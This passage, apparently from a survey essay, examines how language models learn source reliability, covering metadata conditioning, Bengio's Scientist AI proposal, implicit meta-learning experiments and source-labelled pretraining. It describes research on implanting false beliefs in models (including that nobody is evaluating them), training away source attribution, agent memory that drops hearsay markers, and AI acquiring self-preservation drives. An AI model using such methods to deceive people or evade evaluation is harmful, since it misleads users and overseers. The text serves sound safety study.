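Much of the checklist also applies to moral advice. A reader can ask whether the adviser really gave it, knew the facts of the case, meant it seriously and stood to gain from it. Independence matters at least as much as it does for facts. Free writers in Greece and Rome mostly accepted slavery, but they belonged to the class that benefited from it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Competence is harder to establish for moral advice. An adviser can show consistency, knowledge of the circumstances and a willingness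 to reach unwelcome conclusions, but none of these tests the advice as independently as an eclipse on the predicted day tests an astronomer's forecast. A developer who labels some moral writing as reliable is therefore relying on their own moral judgement, which no count of past successes can fully replace.

Hills's objection also points to a practical difference between teaching facts and teaching conduct. Someone who accepts on good authority that a bridge is unsafe knows enough to stay off it. But accepting an authority's word that honesty matters is not enough to act honestly, because a person must also recognise which remarks would be dishonest, including in situations the authority never mentioned.

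## What the training objective rewards, and proposals to change it

When two sources disagree, a historian tries to work out which one is right, but ordinary training doesn't directly reward a language model for doing so. Filtering, data weighting and metadata conditioning all change what a model predicts about a disputed claim, and simple arithmetic shows how much each can change it.

### An encyclopedia and a forum

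Suppose 1,000 training documents either support or reject claim A. Of these, 300 come from an encyclopedia and 700 from a forum. If 95 per cent of the encyclopedia documents and 30 per cent of the forum documents support A, then 285 + 210 = 495 documents support it and 505 reject it.

If a share $p$ of the documents affirm A, and the model gives affirmation a probability $q$, the average loss on that choice is

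$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is zero only where $q = p$, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the share of documents. Plain training therefore pushes the model towards 49.5 per cent, though a real model will not land exactly there because it uses the same parameters for millions of subjects.

| Treatment | Probability of A that training favours |
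|---|---|
| Plain training | 495 / 1,000 = 49.5% |
| Encyclopedia counted three times | (855 + 210) / 1,600 = 66.6% |
| Forum filtered out | 285 / 300 = 95% |
| Conditioning, with the encyclopedia's label | 95% |
| Conditioning, with the forum's label | 30% |
| Conditioning, with no label and no clue to the source | 49.5% |

Weighting has diminishing returns. The developer would have to count the encyclopedia 28 times to reach 90 per cent, and no weight, however large, would achieve more than 95 per cent. The same weight also applies to every other subject, including any that the forum's members know better than the encyclopedia's editors do.

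A model trained with labels but questioned without one has to guess the source. Its answer is then an average:

$$P(A) = P(\text{encyclopedia}) \times 0.95 + P(\text{forum}) \times 0.30$$

With no clue to the source, the model assigns a 30 per cent chance to the encyclopedia and 70 per cent to the forum, so its answer is again 49.5 per cent. If the question's wording is nine times as common in the encyclopedia as in the forum, the chance that the source is the encyclopedia rises to 79 per cent, and the answer rises to 82 per cent. A cooldown on the same mixture of documents doesn't help, because it trains the model directly towards answering 49.5 per cent when no source is labelled. A cooldown on encyclopedia articles alone would help, but it amounts to filtering the data late in training.

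The label makes prediction easier, cutting the average loss on this choice across the 1,000 documents from 0.69 to 0.49. But the reduction is the same whether A is true or false. The documents are equally consistent with A being true, the encyclopedia mostly right and the forum mostly wrong, or with A being false and the forum more reliable than the encyclopedia.

Conditioning therefore teaches a model to predict what each source would say. It teaches the model which source is right only if something else in the data rewards that judgement. Suppose the corpus also contains calculations that settle hundreds of other claims, and the encyclopedia agrees with them far more often than the forum does. A model that learns this pattern will predict the calculations better. Whether it then favours the encyclopedia on A, where it has neither a calculation nor a label, depends on how it generalises.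 Researchers have tested this in small experiments on what they call implicit meta-learning.

### Choosing what to condition on

A model that can give one source's answer on request is useful even if training never settles which source is right. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed treating a language model as a predictor of the text that the world might produce, and getting useful work from it by carefully choosing what to condition it on. Metadata in the training text, such as a document's origin and date, would let developers specify that condition more precisely and help them steer how the model generalises to new requests. Their main worry was that a capable predictor, asked for excellent research, might predict what a malign AI would write, so they wanted conditions that made a careful human the most likely author.

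This approach works within the limit shown by the arithmetic. Even with the best label, the model gives the encyclopedia's answer, including its errors, and no label makes it give an answer that none of the sources would give. Hubinger and colleagues presented their work as a guide to using predictive models safely without solving the harder problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, when training has only taught it to produce what people would write.

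### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to change the training objective, mainly to make AI safer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they set out the theory of a system they call the Scientist AI. They argue that a model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for pleasing people adds further goals nobody chose. Their proposal starts by changing how a model treats its sources.

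The developers would start by rewriting the training data, a step the team calls contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements would be recorded as factual observations. Everything else would become a communication act, a record that a named source said something, with the place and date. In the team's example, the Flat Earth Society states in its list of frequently asked questions that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The rewritten data would record only that the society stated this in 2025, which is true. Likewise, the Tim Cook joke would become a record that a user of a humour forum wrote it.

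The model, called the Predictor, then learns to give probabilities to statements instead of continuing text. Given a statement $y$ and a context $x$, its target is

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D)$$

where $D$ is the rewritten dataset and $P_0$ is a prior, a starting set of probabilities that favours simple explanations of the world. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner with that prior would reach after seeing all the data. The authors require a training objective that reaches its minimum only there.

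Most of the interesting statements are latent, meaning that no record gives their truth. Whenever a record says that source S asserted X, a second component, the Explainer, has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations. It can add others, for instance that S belongs to a group with a shared false belief. The Predictor must give each a probability, and training rewards the explanations that best account for the records. In the simplest case,

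$$P(S \text{ said } X) = P(S \text{ said } X \mid X)\,P(X) + P(S \text{ said } X \mid \neg X)\,P(\neg X)$$

Historians reason about witnesses in this way. Suppose one encyclopedia article affirms A and one forum post denies it. If A is true, the article affirms it with probability 0.95 and the post denies it with probability 0.70, as in the earlier example. If A is false, suppose those probabilities are 0.10 and 0.75. The likelihood ratio is then 9.5 for the article and 0.93 for the post. Starting from even odds, the probability of A rises to 0.90, and the post barely changes the result. The figures of 0.10 and 0.75 have to come from other questions, where the data show how often each source affirms or denies false claims.

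Finally, a user can ask about A in either form. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained that asking what somebody would say gets the answer an ordinary language model gives, while asking in the factual form gets the probability that the claim is true. In the example, the system could report both that a forum post has a 0.30 probability of affirming A and that A is probably true.

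Without the latent statements, contextualised data would be an elaborate kind of source label, similar to proposals to mark all untrusted training text as untrusted. The model would again learn only what each source tends to say.

### What the honesty claims assume

Under Bengio and colleagues' narrow definition, a Predictor is honest if its answers depend on its prior, its data and the range of models it can represent, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

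Their argument that it will also be accurate requires several assumptions. The range of possible world models must include a correct one, and the data must become more and more informative about it. The data must not have been selected to produce a particular effect. Explanations based on facts must also do better than explanations based only on what people say. The authors think they will, because a single fact, such as a property of a compound, can explain what many people say in many settings, while an explanation based only on what people say has to treat each setting separately.

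Existing models offer some support for that last assumption. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio on making AI honest and safe*, pointed out that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories, however often people repeat them. So plain training does not always produce the simple average. Bengio agreed that current models probably represent truth internally, but said this isn't enough, because users have no way of phrasing a question that reliably elicits it.

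The strongest assumption is convergence, meaning that with enough computing the Predictor comes close to the posterior on almost all the questions users will ask. It follows that confident errors become rare, where an error means confidence that the posterior does not share. If the Predictor gives a claim more than 95 per cent and the posterior gives it less than 90, the two differ by more than 5 points, and by assumption such gaps become rare. The proof is sound, but nearly all of the difficulty lies in the assumption, since nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic body of text. The assumption also allows confident errors on unusual questions after any finite amount of training, as the paper acknowledges.

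A trusted prediction can make itself true. If voters believe a forecast, either candidate might win because the system predicted it. To keep the system honest, Bengio and colleagues therefore also forbid any training signal based on what happens after it releases an answer. A separate guardrail withholds answers that would raise the estimated risk of a specified harm. Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

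### The proposal against the seven criteria

Measured against the historians' and philosophers' criteria, the design builds in some and leaves others for the model to learn.

| Criterion | What the design does |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Records the source, place and date, but takes them as given |
| Access to the facts | Leaves it to the Explainer and Predictor to infer |
| Competence | Leaves it to be inferred |
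| Candour | Leaves it to be inferred, though intentions can be latent statements |
| Purpose of the text | Partly built in: greetings, jokes and preferences never count as facts |
| Independence | Allows copying as an explanation, but does not require the Explainer to consider it |
| Corroboration | Built in: one statement, "X is true", has to help explain every source's report |

Authenticity is a weak point because the mathematics assumes that every record is true. A record that Pascal wrote one of Vrain-Lucas's letters would be false, but the system would treat it as certain. In his talk, Bengio said that developers must secure the pipeline to ensure that each page comes from the site named in its record. That protects against tampering with web pages, but a forged letter needs a more cautious record, such as "Vrain-Lucas sold a letter bearing Pascal's name".

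Whether the system treats sources as independent matters just as much. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a large number of people claiming the Earth is flat would not persuade the system, because shared false beliefs would explain their statements better than a flat Earth would. But if the Explainer fails to propose that the forum's members copied one another, the Predictor could count 700 posts as 700 independent witnesses. The arithmetic in the previous section shows how large the resulting error can be.

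### Who decides what is verified

According to Bengio's interview with 80,000 Hours, engineers would decide which records may use the factual form, and would do so for whole databases, not for individual statements. Since text counts as an assertion by default, the decision affects only a small class of material, mainly computer-checked proofs, program outputs and scientific observations. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That seems plausible for scattered errors, but less so for a database that is wrong in one direction, such as the readings of a badly calibrated instrument, because every explanation would have to fit those readings.

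The boundary between verified facts and things people have said is also hard to draw. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but their definition covers only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs, and they write elsewhere that scientific theories should count as things people have said. Treating this claim as verified is harmless, but engineers would face the same choice over less settled science.

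Very little text qualifies under any interpretation. Writing on history, politics and psychology consists almost entirely of what people have said. Bengio concedes this, but he told Wiblin that the system could not learn without any verified claims. He thinks these claims matter mainly because they teach the model a form of language in which statements describe the world, and less because of their content. The model then uses the latent statements to practise that form on subjects where nothing is verified.

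Wiblin was unsure whether a habit learned from mathematics would carry over to psychology. Bengio replied that the likely failure is low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1, which he would prefer to false certainty. A worse failure is that "X is true" might come to mean "respectable sources say X". Where respectable sources are nearly always right, the two meanings predict the data almost equally well, and the difference would show only on questions where those sources are wrong. In his talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out drift in the meaning of latent statements.

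Bengio and colleagues reply that a latent statement has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements in addition to one set of reports, so a hidden second meaning would compress the data less well. They think this needs testing. One test would compare the system's answers about the same claim in the two forms, and another would check that rewording a claim leaves its probability unchanged. They also accept that a model could hold beliefs that never appear as sentences, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved.

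The design helps even less with moral claims. The system would record that someone said torture is wrong, and everyone can accept that record as true whatever their views on ethics. The proposal includes no guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth, even if moral truth exists. A developer who wants a model to have good values would get help with facts about an action's consequences and what people think of it, but not with whose moral judgement to trust.

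### Whether automatic rewriting keeps the attribution

Contextualisation would have to run automatically over an enormous amount of text, and a program that rewrites a sentence can leave out who said it. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, studied this failure in the memory systems of AI agents, which condense conversations into stored notes. In the opening example, an agent is told that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory system drops the fact that this was hearsay and stores that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026. A later step then gives Alice access she should not have.

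Kwon built a tool that compares a note with its source, and tested how well it recognises wording such as negation and attribution in sentences that other researchers had annotated. A word list found 94 per cent of negations in text it had not been tuned on, but only 49 per cent of attributions in political news, because there is no complete list of the ways English attributes a statement to someone else. Kwon added forty terms to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions, which raised detection on that set from 25 to 92 per cent, but the longer list caught only 14 per cent of a new set written in the same style. On a sample of 200 sentences, a language model found 60 per cent of attributions, while the list found 45 per cent.

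The failure accounted for 55 per cent of the bad notes from conversations containing hearsay, but 7 per cent of those from business email, where most bad notes added something that was not in the source.

These results bear on the Scientist AI only indirectly. Kwon studied condensed notes, whereas a contextualising program could keep the original sentence word for word and put the source's name in front. That would preserve the outer attribution, which usually comes from the web address or another record. Attributions inside the text are harder to preserve. If a newspaper writes that a minister had, by one official's account, already resigned, the program has to extract the claim from that sentence to create the latent statement "the minister had resigned". If it misses the official, it will treat the newspaper as vouching for the resignation. Bengio and colleagues expect errors in contextualisation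 to be rare, and propose to handle them by checking data quality and having the system abstain when it is uncertain. Kwon's figures suggest that missed attributions might not be rare, at least with the methods tested.

### What exists so far

The 2026 paper sets requirements for the system but contains no finished algorithm for contextualisation and no experiments. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, lists no model trained on contextualised data among its research, though it does list an experiment on whether language models notice disturbances to their internal activity. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail to attach to other companies' models. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would contribute up to 300 million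 Canadian dollars. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said that researchers were still building the system.

Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, the team would train models of fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch on contextualised data, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. In the other, they would use the new objective to continue training a larger existing model. The second is much cheaper for a model of a given size, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to training from scratch.

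Early work has shown that the results are hard to measure with benchmarks. Bengio said that most openly available models score lower on benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A drop in scores after training on contextualised data would therefore not show that the new objective had made the model less capable.

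## Small experiments on whether models learn whom to trust

A model can learn from source labels which source is right only if something else in the training data settles some of the disputed claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a small corpus with that property for *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They first circulated the work in 2023, and researchers have since run several experiments in response to it.

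### Two tags and 4,000 aliases

The team took 4,000 of the most widely read-about people in a database of notable figures, half of them women, and gave each a meaningless alias such as "xyz". The training text contained two kinds of short document. Question-and-answer pairs gave facts about an alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Definitions identified the person behind the alias, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word of each definition, here "qwerty", was a tag of six random characters that served as a source label.

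Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, while those with the unreliable tag did not. For example, if an unreliable definition identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates, such as that abc lived in the United Kingdom. Both tags were random strings, so the model could not know from earlier training which one to trust. Pretraining researchers do something similar when they replace web addresses with meaningless codes.

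The team fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

| Stage | People | What the model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Reliable tag: definitions, and answers that fit them |
| 1 | 1,000 | Unreliable tag: definitions, and answers that contradict them |
| 1 | 400 | Answers about an alias, with no definition |
| 1 | 400 | Answers under the person's real name |
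| 2 | 320 | Reliable tag: definitions only |
| 2 | 320 | Unreliable tag: definitions only |
| 2 | 320 | A tag the model had never seen: definitions only |
| Neither | 240 | Nothing, for comparison |

By the end of stage 1, the model had seen each tag on 1,000 definitions, and the training data included five relevant answers for each definition. Stage 2 contained no answers, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The team then asked the model about the people from stage 2, using their aliases and no tags, and scored the answers as if every stage 2 definition were true. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and groupings.

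The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. It could reproduce the text of both sets of definitions equally well, so the difference came from how much it used them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall. In stage 1, definitions with the unreliable tag had made answers slightly worse than no definition would have, so the model never learned to ignore them completely.

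Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and researchers usually produce it with algorithms that search for parameters from which further training works especially well. Here, ordinary next-token training on stage 1 was enough to change what the model learned from the documents in stage 2. The test questions carried no tag, so the result concerns what the model treats as true by default, as well as its ability to imitate a source on request.

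### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The team varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. It distinguished between the tags more as the reliable one became more accurate and the unreliable one less so. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. Wineburg's student who trusted a passage because it came from a textbook made the same kind of mistake.

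Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, perhaps partly because smaller models have learned too little about Socrates to detect that an answer doesn't fit him. The team also found the effect in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They count T5, a model with a different design, as another replication, but their detailed results for it are much less clear. On a second dataset, of questions about films and books, T5 seems not to show the two-stage effect.

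The effect was dependable only when the person's name came last in the definition. If the alias followed the name, the model did badly and in most tests showed no preference between the tags. This fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. The test questions start from the alias, so the model must have learned to get from the alias to the name.

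The effect does not require pretrained knowledge. The team trained a much smaller model from scratch on a puzzle in which aliases stood for numbers, and found a weak but statistically clear effect over 50 runs. When they supplied more training answers per alias, accuracy rose easily to 99 per cent and the definitions stopped making any difference. A model that can work out an answer directly gains little from what a source says, so a source's reliability probably matters most for claims that seldom appear elsewhere in the data.

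### Two possible explanations

One explanation concerns the direction in which each document pushes the parameters. Write $L_d$ for the loss on a definition and $L_q$ for the loss on a question about the same person. A small training step on the definition, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the question by about

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_d = -\eta \, \lVert \nabla L_q \rVert \, \lVert \nabla L_d \rVert \cos\varphi$$

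where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition and answer no better than before. On this hypothesis, stage 1 brings the two gradients into line for documents with the reliable tag, and the alignment carries over to new documents with that tag.

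The team checked this by measuring the gradients for the stage 2 definitions after stage 1, before the model had trained on any of them. The cosine was higher for the reliable tag and the gradients were longer, so both factors in the formula favoured it. It is still unclear why stage 1 has this effect. According to one theory, training in small batches favours parameters for which the gradients of different examples agree. The preference for the reliable tag did weaken as the team enlarged the batches, and it nearly vanished when one batch held the whole dataset. But accuracy on everything else also fell, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

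The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions from the two tags in slightly different ways, and learn during stage 1 to look up only those with the reliable tag when it answers. To test this, the team trained linear probes to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity during a question. The probes failed with the usual word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag, presumably because the model had then learned to predict the tag from the alias. Since the preference appears even where the probes fail, the model probably doesn't recall a claim's source and decide whether to trust it when it answers. Instead, it seems to discount unreliable claims as it learns. It would then have no usable record of where a belief came from, so it couldn't go back and strike out whatever rested on a bad source, as a historian can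 after discovering a forgery.

Learning to read one tag as "this is true" and the other as "this is false" does not seem to fully explain the effect either. The team replaced the tags with "is" and "is not" and trained the model only on definitions. The model absorbed the "is" statements better when the test asked for a name, but not when it asked about attributes such as the person's country. These ordinary words therefore reproduced only part of the effect that the random tags had after stage 1.

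### The tag nobody had vouched for

One result has no agreed explanation. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on people introduced by the tag it had never seen than on those introduced by the reliable tag. If stage 1 had taught it to trust the reliable tag, it should have done better on the people introduced by that tag.

The model may have learned mainly to distrust the unreliable tag, which would resemble the default trust in testimony that Reid and Coady defend. More mundanely, an unfamiliar string may cause larger updates simply because it is new. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. The result disappeared when they trained on both stages' data at once, and the reliable tag then had the larger effect. Pretraining is more like this mixed version, because a site's track record and its new claims arrive together.

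### Two older tests

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues ran a simpler test on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot's task differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description without a source, which agreed with one of the outlets. They then tested which outlet's description the model would give for the other 20.

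| How often unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave the TechNews description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which outlet was more reliable. These figures are far larger than the gap Krasheninnikov and colleagues found between their tags, but the task was easier. The unsourced descriptions had the same form as the answers the test asked for, so the model only had to learn that unsourced text tends to agree with TechNews.

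The test also measured only recall. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether the model would act as the reliable outlet described, for example by answering in German, the results were inconclusive. In a separate experiment without competing sources, even small models could recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but GPT-3 acted on the descriptions only 17 per cent of the time when it had no worked examples.

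Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked how much a model can store when most of its training text is useless. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving details such as a person's birth date, university and employer. In the main test, an eighth of the text described people who each appeared about 100 times during training. The rest was junk, drawn from a pool so large (100 million people) that most never appeared twice.

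| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| 7/8 junk | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | about 1/3 |
| 7/8 junk, with a special token before useful text | 100 | about 1/2 |
| 7/8 junk, with a special token before useful text | 300 | 1 |
| 7/8 highly repetitive text about 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |

Adding a single token before each useful biography recovered most of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can identify on their own which sites are rich in high-quality knowledge.

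In that conclusion, "useful" means only "often repeated". All the people were invented, so the junk biographies were no less accurate than the others, and they differed only in being repeated less often. The model could use the token to identify which text was worth storing. A site whose rumours people repeat everywhere would get the same benefit as an encyclopedia. The experiment is good evidence that a label can affect how much a model retains, but it provides no evidence that the label helps the model separate true claims from false ones.

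### When famous names made no difference

If models learn to trust reliable sources, they should believe an implanted falsehood more readily when respected people and institutions endorse it. Slocum and colleagues tested this in their work on implanting beliefs with synthetic documents. They had another language model revise the documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed them to believable but fictional ones, and a third removed affiliations and other signs of credibility. The trained model believed the claims about equally in all three cases.

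Replacing technical vocabulary with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The drop was largest on a test that gives the model highly technical text, so familiarity with the vocabulary could explain it.

Other changes mattered much more. The team began with poor documents that contradicted the invented background story in places, referred to the fact only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the story, or having them support the fact more directly, substantially increased the model's belief in the fact. Making them look more realistic had a much smaller effect. Drawing the same number of documents from more distinct prompts hardly changed how the model answered direct questions, but made it much better at using the fact in indirect reasoning.

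These findings can be reconciled with the tag experiments, because training rewarded the model for distinguishing between labels only in the tag experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags predicted which definitions would fit the answers, so a model that attended to them could reduce its loss. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every institution, real or fictional, supported the same story, and no document showed any of them being wrong, so the model gained nothing by telling them apart. A famous university could have influenced the model only through a reputation learned in pretraining. That reputation might not extend to a document that only mentions the university, since people on the web often mention well-known names to seem credible.

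The number of documents may also have hidden a difference. If a reader counted each of the 40,000 documents as a separate witness with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, together they would multiply the odds by about $10^{173}$. Raising every ratio to 1.02 would make no detectable difference. A historian would count the documents as a single witness, because one program wrote them all from one description, but the fine-tuned models did not behave that way. According to Slocum and colleagues, the method still works on models that know about it.

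The comparison between credibility and consistency is also slightly uneven. The team tested consistency by repairing bad documents, which left plenty of room for improvement, but tested credibility by altering documents that already worked well. A fairer test of reputation would use a few documents from a source with a good record in training and a few from a source with a bad record, with the two sources disagreeing about the same fact.

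### Errors that follow a rule

Most web text carries no dependable sign of its reliability, so it matters whether training favours correct claims when nothing labels them as correct. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random. In others, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, so the wrong solutions were consistent with one another.

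Measuring the preference takes some care. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.50 and divides the other 0.50 equally among twelve possible errors, or about 0.04 each. The correct solution beats any one error easily, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the errors that could have occurred:

$$s = \frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}$$

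Here $s$ is the correct solution's share, $p$ is its probability, and $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the probabilities of the possible errors. A model that only copies the frequencies scores 50 per cent.

| How the errors arose | 86 million parameters | 418 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.0% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| From one false rule | 48.8% | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| From several, with a visible cue to which | not tested | 44.7% | 43.7% |

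The models modestly favoured the truth when the errors were random, but showed no preference when the errors followed one rule. The wrong solutions behind the 48.8 per cent figure were slightly shorter, and shorter text is more probable, so the figure isn't evidence that the models favoured falsehood. In the bottom row, a digit in the problem determined which of about ten wrong answers appeared, and the correct share fell below half. The models may have leaned towards the false system or only been less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results can't show which. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct solution still outweighed the error that the digit selected, by 65 to 35.

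The preference for correct solutions persisted even when random errors outnumbered them. With four errors for each correct solution, copying the frequencies would give 20 per cent correct, and an 86-million-parameter model gave 36 per cent. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the model preferred whichever kind of solution was more common. With the rule supplying 80 per cent of the solutions, it preferred the wrong one in 90 per cent of pairs. Krestnikov found that consistent errors had a similar effect in Wikipedia paragraphs where a program had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo".

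Historians value corroboration for a similar reason, except that the agreement in Krestnikov's data is across problems rather than between two witnesses to one event. Correct solutions all follow the rules of arithmetic, so learning from one helps to predict the next, while a random slip helps to predict nothing. A false rule removes that advantage because the errors it produces also help to predict one another. Historians could discount the Templars' matching confessions once they knew that one inquisitor was behind them. Krestnikov's models had no information about the solutions' sources, so they could not detect that thousands of matching errors had a single origin. A source label could provide that information, although Krestnikov did not test one.

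In the revised paper, Krestnikov withdraws the explanation given in the title, that training favours truth because a true system takes less information to describe. Two experiments designed to show this turned out to measure how probability was divided among several errors. Training did favour the truth over one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters, and this exception is unexplained.

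### A tag that turns belief on

All the labels so far describe a document's source or usefulness, but Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a label that states the fact itself. Safety testers sometimes want a model to believe something false, such as that nobody is evaluating it. Instilling such beliefs through synthetic document finetuning takes a new training run for each set, so Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would believe whatever appeared in a "facts" tag in its prompt.

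They invented thousands of facts, wrote documents that assumed each one, and put that fact in the tag before each document. The model trained on the document but not on the tag, as in metadata conditioning. They mixed in some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Then they put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning that the information came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent for the original 8-billion-parameter model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

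The model held the belief less firmly than a model trained on the fact itself. It retracted more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The team also searched the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong" and found few, which suggests that it did not internally represent the claim as false. They caution that a model may just have learned to go along with the tag.

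The original model often went along with the tagged fact too, but it nearly always said that the fact came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count such answers as failures and penalised them in a further stage of reinforcement learning. Keeping the attribution is part of source criticism, and the Scientist AI proposal would build it into the training data. This experiment shows that training can remove the habit of attribution as well as instil it.

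The team also tried three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters. All three produced the same level of belief when the fact was in the tag. At the lowest rate, belief without the tag stayed where it had been before training, but at the two higher rates the model began to believe the facts even when the tag was absent. The learning rate, which has nothing to do with the source, can therefore determine whether a model believes what it learned from labelled text when the label is missing. A developer would want the model to believe an encyclopedia's claims without the label, but not those of an untrustworthy forum.

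### What fine-tuning cannot show about pretraining

Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model ideal conditions for learning about sources. Each of the two tags appeared on a thousand definitions, and the training data contained five answers about every person defined. The model went through this material 20 times. A web corpus, by contrast, has millions of sites, many of which contribute only a few pages, and nothing else in the corpus confirms or refutes most of their claims. Small experiments can show that a model can learn from a source's track record, but they can't show that the web contains enough evidence of sources' track records for a model to do so.

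Each tag was also equally reliable on every question. Real sources are good on some subjects and poor on others, but none of these experiments tested whether a model can learn that a site is right about engine repair and wrong about vaccines. The experiments also didn't include two sources that copied each other, so they don't show whether a model could learn to discount a copy.

The Pythia experiment also differs from pretraining in its timing. Pythia had already learned a good deal about Socrates before it was trained on either tag, and it used that knowledge to detect the false definitions. In pretraining, a model has to learn about the world and its sources at the same time, so early on it has little to check a source against. The from-scratch experiment suggests that a model can learn both together, but its facts were only numbers and the effect was weak.

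The preference for the reliable tag could grow or shrink in full pretraining runs, which use both larger models and larger batches. In the experiments, larger models showed a stronger preference, but larger batches weakened it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used batches of 256 documents with at most 64 tokens each, whereas pretraining batches commonly contain millions of tokens. The preference could vanish in pretraining if the weakening depends on a batch's absolute size, but it could survive if the weakening depends on the batch's share of the whole dataset, since even a huge batch is a tiny fraction of a web corpus.

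## Pretraining with source labels attached

Several teams have trained models from scratch on ordinary text with source labels attached. Most wanted cheaper training or closer control over what the model writes, and chose their tests accordingly.

### Control codes

Source labels were first used to control what a model writes. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. They began every passage with a code for the collection it came from, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or one section of Reddit, and for general web pages they added the address. Changing the code changed how the model continued the same opening words. Given "A knife", it wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider under the Horror code, and a four-star product review under the Reviews code. Users could also request a page for a particular subject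 or date by inventing a plausible address.

Keskar and colleagues also used the model in the opposite direction, to guess where a text came from. The model gives any text $x$ a probability under each code $c$, and Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into a ranking of possible sources:

$$P(c \mid x) \propto P(x \mid c)\,P(c)$$

Historians do something similar when they attribute an unsigned document by its language. The method measures only resemblance, so it would attribute a good imitation of an encyclopedia article to the encyclopedia. CTRL was also never trained to write without a code, because every passage in its training data had one.

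### Labels for nine-tenths of training

Gao and colleagues at Princeton wanted a model that would benefit from labels during training and work without them afterwards. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put each document's domain name, the part of a web address that identifies the site, on a line above the text. For the last 10 per cent, the cooldown, they used fresh documents without labels. They did not restart anything at the switch, and the learning rate kept falling along the same curve.

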